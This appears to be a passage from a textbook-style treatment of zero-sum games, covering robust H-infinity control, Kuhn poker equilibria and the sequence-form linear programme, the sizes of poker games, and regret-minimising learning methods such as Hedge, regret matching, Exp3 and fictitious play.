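Because $P/D = P - 1$, the controller's strategy is $u = -(P-1)x$. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/g^2$, the equation reduces to $\alpha P^2 - \alpha P - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $P = \frac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1 + 4/\alpha}\big)$.

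For $g^2 = 4$ this gives $P \approx 1.758$. The controller uses $u = -0.758x$, and nature pushes the state away from zero with $w = 0.190x$. Without an adversary, $g$ is infinite, $P \approx 1.618$, and the controller corrects deviations less strongly, with $u = -0.618x$. Value iteration from zero approaches the solution quickly, with $P = 1, 1.571, 1.721, 1.751$ in the first four rounds.

The derivation requires nature's problem to have a maximum, so the coefficient of $w^2$ in the bracket, $P - g^2$, must be negative. At $g^2 = 1.5$, value iteration gives $P = 1$ and then $P = 1.75$, which exceeds $g^2$. With three stages left the coefficient is therefore positive, and nature can make the cost arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough disturbance. The same happens for every $g^2$ below 2, though it takes more stages the closer $g^2$ is to 2. At exactly 2 the formula gives $P = 2$ and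 $u = -x$, which cancels the whole deviation and leaves $w$ as the next state. The charge of $2w^2$ at each stage then offsets the cost of $2w^2$ at the next, so the total never exceeds twice the square of the starting state.

### H-infinity control

Suppose that the system starts at $x = 0$, where the value is zero. The controller's guarantee then says that for every disturbance,

$$\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2) \;\le\; g^2 \sum_t w_t^2 .$$

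The number $g$ therefore limits how much the system amplifies disturbances. George Zames posed the problem of making this amplification as small as possible in 1981, and it became known as H-infinity control. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard recast it as a zero-sum dynamic game in their 1991 book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. For a system $x' = Ax + Bu + Dw$ with stage cost $x^\top Q x + u^\top u - g^2 w^\top w$, the scalar equation becomes

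$$P = Q + A^\top P \Lambda^{-1} A, \qquad \Lambda = I + \big(BB^\top - g^{-2} DD^\top\big)P,$$

and the condition $P < g^2$ becomes the requirement that $g^2 I - D^\top P D$ have only positive eigenvalues.

The scalar system shows how much the caution raises the cost. If the controller uses $u = -kx$ with $k$ between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a constant push $w$ that lasts a long time. The state settles at $w/k$, and the cost per stage is $(1 + 1/k^2)w^2$. With no disturbance, the total cost from $x = 1$ is $(1+k^2)/(k(2-k))$, which is also the average cost per stage when the disturbance is random noise with variance 1.

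| Design | $k$ | Cost from $x=1$ without disturbance | Worst cost per unit of $w^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| $g^2 = 4$ | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.739 |
| $g^2 = 2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The moderate design has a 3% higher cost in ordinary conditions and lowers the worst-case amplification by 24%. The extreme design has a 24% higher cost and lowers the amplification by 45%. Here the complaint about pessimism applies far more to the extreme design than to the moderate one, and the engineer can adjust how cautious the design is by changing a single number.

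### Learning a robust controller

All of this requires the coefficients of the system. In 2007 Asma Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf showed that Q-learning can find the H-infinity controller without them. The function to learn is the bracket in the Shapley equation, which for the scalar system with $g^2 = 4$ is

$$Q(x,u,w) = 2.758x^2 + 2.758u^2 - 2.242w^2 + 3.517(xu + xw + uw).$$

A quadratic function of three variables has six coefficients, so six sufficiently varied, noise-free observations are enough for each update. The learner computes both players' strategies from the coefficients and never needs the equation for $x'$.

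Other methods directly adjust $k$ and the corresponding gain in nature's strategy. The payoff is neither convex in the controller's gain nor concave in nature's, so gradient methods could in principle stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Kaiqing Zhang, Zhuoran Yang and Başar proved in 2019 that every stationary point in the linear-quadratic game is an equilibrium, and that suitable gradient methods converge to one. These nested methods find the controller's best gain against nature's current strategy, then take a gradient step on nature's strategy. Policy iteration can use the opposite order, finding nature's best strategy against the controller's current gain before changing that gain, and it converges quickly here. At $g^2 = 4$ the gain 0.618 has a worst-case cost of 1.921 from $x = 1$, so its exploitability is 0.163. One step of policy iteration raises the gain to 0.787 and lowers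 the worst-case cost to 1.762, within 0.004 of the value.

In this second order, the learner must start from a gain that already withstands the adversary. A controller with $k = 0.5$ stabilises the system when there is no disturbance, but its worst amplification is $1 + 1/0.25 = 5$. Against an adversary whose penalty is only 4 per unit of $w^2$, its worst-case cost is therefore infinite, and the learner has no gradient to follow. A large update during learning can cause the same failure. In 2021 Zhang, Başar and colleagues showed that certain updates keep every intermediate controller within the required bound without an explicit check, and that a learner can approximate these updates using only simulated costs.

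## Hidden cards: information sets and the linear programme for poker

The Shapley equation works because both players see the state. In poker, each player sees only part of it. A simple example is Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player, the maximiser, checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check, which ends the betting, or bet, and then the first player folds or calls. A player who folds loses one chip. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip, or two if there was a bet.

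### Positions that a player cannot tell apart

A game tree contains every possible course of play. At each node a player moves, chance moves with known probabilities, or the game ends with a payoff. Kuhn poker begins with a chance move that picks one of six equally likely deals. Each deal leads to four decision nodes and five endings, so the tree has 24 decision nodes and 30 endings.

An information set groups the nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the first player has the jack or the king, so those two nodes belong to the same set. Every information set in the game contains two nodes, and each player has six sets. The first player has one per card at the start and one per card after checking and facing a bet. The second player has one per card after a check and one per card after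 a bet. The available actions must be the same at every node of a set, because otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart (Farina, 2023, *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*).

Working backwards from the end now fails. A second player with the queen should call a bet from the jack, winning two chips, and fold to a bet from the king, losing one, but has to act the same way at both nodes. Suppose the first player always bets the king and bets the jack with probability $p$. Given a bet, the chance of facing the jack is $p/(1+p)$, and calling beats folding only if $p > 1/3$. The right response to a bet, even one made with the king, therefore depends on how often the first player bets the jack, in a different branch of the tree. That frequency depends in turn on how often the second player calls. For this reason, Bošanský (2018), in *Algorithms for Solving Dynamic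 Games with Imperfect Information*, notes that algorithms typically have to consider the game as a whole.

### Two ways to randomise, and a forgetful player

A pure strategy in Kuhn poker fixes an action at each of a player's six information sets, so each player has $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies. A mixed strategy draws one of them at random before play. A behaviour strategy instead randomises separately at each information set, so it needs only six probabilities.

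Mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent if the player has perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they once knew or did. Formally, all nodes in an information set must have the same record of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same outcome probabilities against every opponent, and vice versa. At each information set, the equivalent behaviour strategy gives each action its probability among the plans that allow play to reach that set. For example, suppose that with the queen the first player chooses the plan "bet" half the time and "check, then call" the other half. The equivalent behaviour strategy bets with probability 1/2 and, after a check and a bet, always calls.

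The theorem fails for a forgetful player. A spy leaves a package in one of two lockers in the morning and must collect it in the evening, but by then has forgotten which locker it was. A guard picks one locker to watch all day without knowing the spy's choices. The spy gets 1 for returning to the correct locker while the guard watches the other, and 0 otherwise. A mixed strategy that draws "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability wins half the time, whichever locker the guard watches. A behaviour strategy chooses left with probability $p$ in the morning and, independently, with probability $q$ in the evening. It wins with probability $pq$ if the guard watches the right locker and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the guard watches the left. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, and no behaviour strategy can guarantee the spy more than that.

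The guard cannot hold the spy below 1/2, since a spy who always uses the less watched locker wins at least half the time. In behaviour strategies the lower value is therefore 1/4 and the upper value 1/2, so the game has no equilibrium. Bošanský notes that forgetting can make strategies exponentially smaller, but also makes games much harder to solve. But McMahan stresses that with perfect recall the tree has to record every past action and chance event, so it grows exponentially with the length of the game.

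### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Several choices in Kuhn poker are easy. A player who faces a bet should fold the jack and call with the king. After a check, the second player should bet the king, which cannot lose, and check the queen, because a jack would fold to a bet and a king would call. The first player should not bet the queen either, because checking and then calling does at least as well against both cards. Five probabilities remain:

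- $a$, that the first player bets the jack;
- $k$, that the first player bets the king;
- $c$, that the first player calls with the queen after checking;
- $b$, that the second player bets the jack after a check;
- $d$, that the second player calls a bet with the queen.

The first player's expected payoff in each deal is as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Expected payoff |
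|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | $-1 + a(2-3d)$ |
| Jack | King | $-1 - a$ |
| Queen | Jack | $1 + b(3c-2)$ |
| Queen | King | $-1 - c$ |
| King | Jack | $1 + (1-k)b$ |
| King | Queen | $1 + kd$ |

Let $S$ be the sum of the six payoffs, so that the value of a hand is $S/6$. Collecting terms in two ways gives

$$S = a - c + d(k-3a) + b(3c-1-k) = -b + a(1-3d) + c(3b-1) + k(d-b).$$

If the second player chooses $b = d = 1/3$, every bracket in the last expression is zero, and $S = -1/3$ whatever the first player does. If the first player chooses $k = 3a$ and $c = a + 1/3$, both brackets in the middle expression are zero, and $S = a - c = -1/3$ whatever the second player does. The value of the game is therefore $-1/18$, so the first player loses an average of one chip every 18 hands.

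Since $k$ cannot exceed 1, $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1/3, and each choice gives an equilibrium. The first player has no other equilibrium strategies, because if either bracket in the middle expression were not zero, the second player could push $S$ below $-1/3$ by moving $d$ or $b$ slightly away from 1/3. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, by the same argument applied to a first player with $a$ strictly between 0 and 1/3.

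Betting the jack is a bluff, because it can win only if the opponent folds. If the second player never bluffs ($b = 0$), the first player can safely fold the queen to every bet after a check and always bet the king. The second player's best remaining choice is $d = 1/3$, which gives $S = 1/3$. Giving up the bluff therefore turns the second player's average gain of 1/18 per hand into a loss of 1/18.

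The first player can play optimally without bluffing, but only by never betting the king either. A first player who always bets the king and never the jack loses at least 1/9 per hand against a best response, because the second player folds the queen to every bet. An optimal first player who bluffs bets the king three times as often as the jack, which makes calling and folding equally good for a second player holding the queen. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips against a jack, by winning two instead of losing one, and loses one extra chip against a king.

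Randomising matters even in a game this small. The first player's best pure strategy loses 1/6 per hand against a best response, three times as much as an equilibrium strategy does.

### The sequence form

Listing all pure strategies turns Kuhn poker into a matrix with 64 rows and 64 columns, and larger games produce matrices far too big to write down. Behaviour strategies are compact, but the payoff multiplies their probabilities, and linear programming cannot handle the products. Suppose the first player holds the queen. One strategy always bets, and folds if it faces a bet after checking, while another always checks and then calls. An equal mixture of the two plays "check, then call" half the time, but averaging their probabilities at each information set gives that sequence a probability of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$.

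The sequence form avoids this by storing the products themselves. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions from the start of the game, together with the cards and opponent's actions seen on the way. Its realisation probability is the product of the probabilities that the player gives to those actions. In Kuhn poker the first player has 13 sequences: the empty one, and four for each card. Their realisation probabilities are nonnegative and satisfy

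$$\begin{aligned}
x_{\varnothing} &= 1, \\
x_{\text{J bet}} + x_{\text{J check}} &= x_{\varnothing}, & x_{\text{J check-fold}} + x_{\text{J check-call}} &= x_{\text{J check}}, \\
x_{\text{Q bet}} + x_{\text{Q check}} &= x_{\varnothing}, & x_{\text{Q check-fold}} + x_{\text{Q check-call}} &= x_{\text{Q check}}, \\
x_{\text{K bet}} + x_{\text{K check}} &= x_{\varnothing}, & x_{\text{K check-fold}} + x_{\text{K check-call}} &= x_{\text{K check}}.
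\end{aligned}$$

There is one equation per information set, plus one for the start. We can turn any solution into a behaviour strategy by dividing each sequence's probability by that of the sequence leading up to it. The equilibria above become the following.

| Card | Bet | Check | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $a$ | $1-a$ | $1-a$ | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1 | $2/3-a$ | $a+1/3$ |
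| King | $3a$ | $1-3a$ | 0 | $1-3a$ |

The probability of reaching an ending is the probability of the deal times one realisation probability from each player. If $y$ lists the second player's realisation probabilities, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. Each entry of $A$ is the payoff at an ending times the probability of the chance moves that lead there, summed if several endings share the same pair of sequences. For example, the entry for "jack, bet" against "queen, call" is $-2 \times 1/6 = -1/3$. The matrix is $13 \times 13$, with only 30 nonzero entries.

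Now fix $x$ and consider the second player's best response. For each of the second player's information sets $I$, let $v_I$ be the lowest payoff obtainable from there on, weighted by the probability that chance and the first player lead to it. With the queen facing a bet, folding and calling give the two conditions

$$v_I \le \tfrac16\big(x_{\text{J bet}} + x_{\text{K bet}}\big), \qquad v_I \le \tfrac16\big({-2}x_{\text{J bet}} + 2x_{\text{K bet}}\big).$$

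In longer games, the right-hand side also includes the values of the information sets that may follow the action. These conditions remain linear when $x$ is unknown, so one linear programme can choose $x$ and the values together. Write the first player's equations as $Ex = e$ and the second player's as $Fy = f$, and let $v$ contain one number per information set of the second player and one for the start. The programme is

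$$\text{maximise } f^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e, \qquad F^\top v \le A^\top x, \qquad x \ge 0 .$$

For Kuhn poker the programme has 20 variables, seven equations and 13 inequalities. With $a = 0$ the first player never bets, so the values after a bet are zero. After a check they are 1/3, 0 and −7/18 for a second player with the jack, queen and king, which add up to −1/18. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) explains that the dual programme gives the second player's equilibrium strategy, as it does for an ordinary matrix game.

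Several researchers found the idea independently. Von Stengel credits I. V. Romanovskii (1962), Reinhard Selten (1988), Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) and his own 1996 work. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel also published an efficient method based on the idea in 1996. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) uses the same pair of programmes and calls a vector of realisation probabilities a realisation plan.

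The linear programme's size is proportional to the game tree's, so solving it gives an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With the 2026 linear-programming algorithm, the bound on the number of steps no longer depends on the number of digits in the payoffs. With three players, the programme yields only best responses to fixed opponents. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses this calculation as one step of an approximate method. An earlier exact solver took 1.1 seconds on three-player Kuhn poker with four cards but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours.

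### How large poker games are

Leduc poker, a common test game, has six cards, with three ranks in two suits. Each player gets one card, and after a round of betting a shared card appears and a second round follows. Each round allows at most two bets and has six decision points, and the first round can lead to the second in five ways. If we ignore suits, there are $6 \times 3$ information sets in the first round and $5 \times 6 \times 9$ in the second, for a total of 288. The two players together have 674 sequences.

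In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. The two-player limit version fixes the size of each bet and allows at most four bets per round, so the betting options in one round do not depend on earlier rounds. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts its information sets by multiplying the number of betting situations by the number of strategically different combinations of private and shared cards. The last round has 5,670 betting situations and about 2.43 billion such combinations, which gives $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets.

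The no-limit version allows a bet of any whole number of dollars up to the player's entire stack, subject to a minimum, so the options depend on all the earlier betting. Within a round, the legal actions depend only on the chips a player has left, the bet they face and whether they may check. Johanson therefore counts the betting histories without listing them, by recording how many lead to each combination of these three. For the game used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2010, with blinds (forced opening bets) of \$50 and \$100 and stacks of \$20,000, the count still took nearly two days.

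| Game | Decision nodes in the tree | Information sets | Information sets after merging equivalent cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Leduc poker | 3,780 | 936 | 288 |
| Limit hold'em | $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| No-limit hold'em, \$20,000 stacks | $6.3 \times 10^{164}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{160}$ |

A strategy for limit hold'em takes up 33 terabytes at one byte per action. No computer could store a complete strategy for this version of no-limit hold'em, because the number of information sets is roughly the square of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

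### Where the linear programme stops being usable

The linear programme has to store the payoff matrix as well as the strategies, and the matrix can be far larger. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, solved Leduc poker with 13 ranks (12,014 sequences and 95,056 nonzero payoffs) in a quarter of a second. They also tested eight river endgames from matches that the program Libratus played against professionals. The river is the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, when all five shared cards are known. Even with only a few bet sizes, an endgame with fewer than 100,000 sequences had up to 61 million payoffs, because almost any hand of one player can face almost any hand of the other. The simplex method solved seven of the endgames in 81 seconds to 48 minutes, using two to six gigabytes of memory, and did not finish the eighth within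 an hour.

In *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) ran the same endgames with the full range of bet sizes that Libratus used. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the ordinary programme solved the two smallest endgames but ran out of memory on the third, which had 96 million payoffs.

Poker payoffs can be compressed because, once the betting is over, the cards matter only through which hand is stronger. If we sort the hands by strength, each hand's row of wins and losses is almost the same as the next, so the programme can store only the differences and use a few extra variables to rebuild the full rows. Farina and Sandholm reduced the 96 million entries to fewer than 400,000 this way and solved that endgame in under three minutes. The largest endgame, with 479 million payoffs, took about two and a half hours.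 They know of no games of practical interest outside poker with the structure that their method exploits.

The compressed programme also allowed them to measure how much poker players need to randomise. A strategy without randomness could secure at least 98% of the value in all eight endgames, some of which had fewer bet sizes. The contrast with Kuhn poker probably comes from the number of hands. A player with hundreds of possible hands can always bluff with some and never with others, and the opponent cannot tell which kind the player holds.

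Another way to save memory is to include only part of the game in the programme. The double-oracle method solves the programme for a few sequences of each player, computes both players' best responses in the full game, adds them to the programme and repeats until they bring no improvement. Bošanský applied it to a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of the computers in a network. Solving the full programme took 23 seconds for the version with 495,205 nodes but was not possible for the next version, with 16.7 million nodes, which the double-oracle method solved in 508 seconds.

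Neither technique is enough to solve full limit hold'em. Its game tree has $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ endings, and at eight bytes each their payoffs would fill more than four million terabytes. Merging equivalent hands reduces this number, but the payoffs still far exceed any computer's memory. In 2003 Darse Billings and colleagues therefore applied the linear programme to simplified versions of hold'em with about ten million positions each. Solving the full limit game required counterfactual regret minimisation, which can compute payoffs from the rules as needed and so has to store numbers only for the players' sequences.

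## Regret, adversarial bandits and learning an equilibrium

Linear programming requires a game's payoff matrix, but a player using a learning algorithm only needs to know, after each round of a repeated game, what payoff each action would have given against the opponent's latest strategy. If both players adjust their play well enough, as measured by their regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

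### Regret against an opponent who chooses the payoffs

Suppose that a learner with $K$ actions plays $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner chooses a mixture $x_t$, and an opponent chooses a list $g_t$ of payoffs between 0 and 1, one for each action. The learner earns the average $x_t \cdot g_t$ and then sees the whole list. The external regret is

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T g_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T x_t \cdot g_t ,$$

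the amount by which the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the learner. For a minimiser the payoffs are costs, and the regret is the cost paid minus the cost of the best single action.

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret against the best action in each separate round. With two actions, the opponent can always give a reward of 1 to the action the learner is less likely to choose and 0 to the other. The learner then earns at most $T/2$ in expectation over $T$ rounds, while the best sequence of actions earns $T$.

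A learner must randomise to keep even its external regret small. If its choices are predictable, the opponent can give a reward of 0 to the chosen action and 1 to all the others in each round. The learner then earns nothing, while the rewards of the $K$ actions total $(K-1)T$, so the best action would have earned at least $(K-1)T/K$.

### Hedge and regret matching

Hedge, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (1994) and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1997) developed, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs:

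$$x_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s \le t} g_s(i)\Big).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly the learner reacts. To bound the regret, follow the sum of the weights, which starts at $K$. After $T$ rounds it is at least the weight of the best action, $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is that action's total payoff. In round $t$ the sum grows by the factor $\sum_i x_t(i) e^{\eta g_t(i)}$, which is at most $e^{\eta x_t \cdot g_t + \eta^2/8}$ by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities. Taking logarithms gives

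$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\tfrac12 T \ln K} \quad \text{when } \eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}.$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 107, or about 0.01 per round, whatever the opponent does.

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has no learning rate. The learner records for each action the cumulative regret $r_t(i)$, which is what that action would have earned so far minus what the learner earned. In the next round, the learner plays actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret and never plays the others. If no regret is positive, the learner can play any mixture, usually the uniform one.

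The bound on its regret is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Let $d_t(i) = g_t(i) - x_t \cdot g_t$ be the regret that round $t$ adds. The average of $d_t$ under the mixture $x_t$ is zero, and $x_t$ is proportional to the positive regrets, so the list of new regrets is at right angles to the list of old positive ones. The sum of squared positive regrets therefore grows by at most $\sum_i d_t(i)^2$ per round. If the payoffs in any one round differ by at most $L$, this is at most $KL^2$, and so

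$$R_T \le L\sqrt{KT}.$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, regret matching has a regret bound of 316, which is worse than Hedge's, but it has no parameters to tune. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies regret matching separately at every information set.

### From regret to equilibrium

Let two players repeat a matrix game $A$ for $T$ rounds, with mixtures $x_t$ and $y_t$. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their average mixtures and $\bar u$ for the average payoff. The payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so a row's average payoff over all the rounds equals its payoff against $\bar y$. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

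$$\max_i (A\bar y)_i \le \bar u + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_j (A^\top \bar x)_j \ge \bar u - \varepsilon .$$

The maximiser can earn at most $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against $\bar y$, and $\bar x$ earns at least $\bar u - \varepsilon$ against every strategy of the minimiser. The payoff of $\bar x$ against $\bar y$ lies between these limits, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating, and the averages form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

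*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) states the link as an identity. The sum of the two players' regrets, divided by $T$, equals the highest payoff possible against $\bar y$ minus the lowest payoff possible against $\bar x$. The players can therefore tell how good their average strategies are directly from their regrets.

The argument also proves the minimax theorem. If both players use Hedge for long enough, the upper and lower bounds they guarantee on the payoff become arbitrarily close, so the upper and lower values of the game must be equal.

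### Regret matching by hand

The opening move of the two-stage game solved earlier has the payoff matrix with rows $(6, 2)$ and $(4, 8)$. Its value is 5, and the equilibrium mixtures are $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the maximiser and $(3/4, 1/4)$ for the minimiser. Both players start with uniform mixtures. The rows give 4 and 6 against the minimiser's mixture, and the payoff is 5, so the maximiser's regrets are −1 and 1. Both columns give 5 against the maximiser's mixture, so the minimiser has no regret and plays uniformly again. The first four rounds are as follows.

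| Round | Maximiser plays | Minimiser plays | Payoff | Row regrets so far | Column regrets so far | Maximiser's average | Minimiser's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 5 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 6 | (−3, 1) | (2, −2) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | (−1, 1) | (2, −6) | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
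| 4 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | (2, −10) | (0.125, 0.875) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |

After four rounds the minimiser's average is, partly by luck, exactly the equilibrium mixture, while the maximiser's is far from it. After eight rounds the maximiser's average is exactly $(1/2, 1/2)$, but the minimiser's has moved away to $(7/8, 1/8)$.

The current strategies do not converge. The maximiser plays only the second row in rounds 2 to 4, only the first in rounds 6 to 10, and only the second again in rounds 12 to 23. The minimiser plays only the first column in rounds 3 to 8, only the second in rounds 10 to 13, and only the first again in rounds 16 to 37. Each player adjusts to the other's recent play, and these runs tend to get longer because the accumulated regrets take longer to reverse.

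The averages smooth out these swings. After 37 rounds the maximiser's average strategy is about $(0.48, 0.52)$, which guarantees 4.97, while its current strategy, the first row alone, guarantees only 2. The gap between ceiling and floor at that point is 0.36. It does not shrink in every round, but the regret bound keeps it below $14.2/\sqrt T$, which is 0.142 after 10,000 rounds.

### When the learner sees only one payoff

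A gambler who pulls the arm of one slot machine does not learn what the other machines would have paid. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) studied this problem in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* without assuming anything about how the machines generate their payoffs. In this adversarial bandit, nature fills in a table of payoffs between 0 and 1, with a row for each of $T$ rounds and a column for each of $K$ arms. The learner sees only the entry for the arm chosen in each round.

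Their algorithm Exp3 runs Hedge on estimates of the missing payoffs. It is simplest to work with costs $c_t(i) = 1 - g_t(i)$. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of choosing arm $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat c_t(i) = \begin{cases} c_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if the learner chose arm } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not see the arm's cost. An arm with cost 0.5 and probability 0.1 has an estimate of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The estimate is right on average, but its expected square is $c_t(i)^2/p_t(i)$, so it is noisy for rarely chosen arms.

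The noise does little harm, because Hedge weights each arm's squared estimate by the arm's probability. Following the sum of the weights as before, with the inequality $e^{-z} \le 1 - z + z^2/2$ for $z \ge 0$, gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{t,i} p_t(i)\, \hat c_t(i)^2 \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

The probabilities cancel, so each round adds at most $\eta K/2$ to the bound on expected regret. With the best learning rate, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds this bound is 679, compared with 107 for Hedge when it sees every payoff.

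No algorithm can do much better. Suppose every arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, except for one arm, chosen at random, that pays 1 with probability $1/2 + \Delta$. Telling this arm from the others takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of each, but $T$ rounds allow only $T/K$ pulls per arm on average. If $\Delta$ is $\frac14\sqrt{K/T}$, the learner cannot reliably find the good arm and loses about $\Delta$ in most rounds, which adds up to a constant multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, for example, $\Delta$ is about 0.008. After 1,000 pulls of an arm, the standard error of its average payoff is about 0.016, twice $\Delta$.

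Cesa-Bianchi, in *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, describes the known bounds as tight to within logarithmic factors. In 2009, Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed the factor $\sqrt{\ln K}$ from the upper bound by replacing Hedge's exponential weights with a different rule, so the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

### The bandit as a game against nature

The adversarial bandit is itself a zero-sum game, in which the payoff is the regret, nature is the maximiser and the learner is the minimiser. To make it finite, let every payoff be 0 or 1. This costs no generality, because a learner who receives 0.3 can replace it with the result of a biased coin toss. A pure strategy for nature is a table, and there are $2^{KT}$ of them. A pure strategy for the learner is a rule that picks the next arm from the payoffs seen so far. The minimax theorem then gives

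$$\min_{\text{algorithms}} \; \max_{\text{tables}} \; \mathbb{E}[R_T] \;=\; \max_{\text{priors}} \; \min_{\text{algorithms}} \; \mathbb{E}[R_T].$$

The left side is the minimax regret, the best guarantee a randomised algorithm can give against every table. On the right, nature draws the table from a probability distribution, called a prior, that the learner knows. The Bayesian regret for that prior is the smallest expected regret the learner can achieve. The minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret under the worst prior, so every algorithm gives an upper bound on this value and every prior gives a lower bound. The argument with one slightly better arm gives a lower bound of this kind.

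With two arms and two rounds, there are 16 tables and 8 rules, and the value is 1/2. Nature can guarantee an expected regret of at least 1/2 by putting a single 1 on a random arm in the first round and 0 everywhere else. The learner can keep it to at most 1/2 by picking the first arm at random, staying with it after a payoff of 1 and switching after a payoff of 0. For example, if one arm gives 1 in both rounds and the other gives 0, the learner always plays the good arm in the second round and loses 1/2 on average in the first. The expected regret is at most 1/2 on all the other tables too.

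### An adversary who reacts

In this game nature fixes the table of payoffs in advance, whereas an opponent in a card game can react to the learner's past choices. The calculation for Exp3 still bounds the expected regret against each fixed arm, because the estimates are correct on average given the history so far. But the best arm in hindsight may now depend on the learner's random choices, and bounding the expected regret against that arm takes a modified algorithm with less noisy estimates.

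Small regret also guarantees less here, because regret is calculated from the payoffs that occurred, and different choices would have changed those payoffs. Suppose a learner chooses between two arms, A and B. After a round in which the learner chose A, A pays 0.8 and B pays 1. After a round in which the learner chose B, A pays 0 and B pays 0.2. B is better by 0.2 in every round, so a learner with small regret must choose B almost always, and earns about 0.2 per round. A learner who always chose A would earn about 0.8 per round but have a regret of $0.2T$.

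In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed comparing the learner's payoff with what a fixed arm would have earned if the adversary had reacted to that arm. They called the difference policy regret. No algorithm can keep it small against every adversary. For example, an adversary can pick one of two arms at random in advance, then give a payoff of 1 in every round if the learner picks that arm first and 0 in every round otherwise. Any learner then has an expected policy regret of $T/2$ over $T$ rounds.

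This problem does not arise when the goal is to secure the value of a fixed matrix game, because however the opponent reacts, some row earns at least the value against the average of the columns the opponent played. A learner with regret $R_T$ therefore averages at least the value minus $R_T/T$ per round. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* uses this fact to approach the value of an unknown matrix game at rate $T^{-1/2}$. The link between regret and equilibrium is also unaffected, because its proof uses only the strategies the players actually chose.

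### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the oldest learning method for games. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that when both players of a zero-sum game use the method, their averages approach the set of equilibria. The method is deterministic, so it has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

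Fictitious play can converge slowly. Robinson's proof implies that after $t$ rounds of a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns the gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$. Rock-paper-scissors fits the conjecture. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes how each player chooses the first action once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on. After $9k^2$ rounds the gap is $4/(9k)$, or $4/(3\sqrt t)$.

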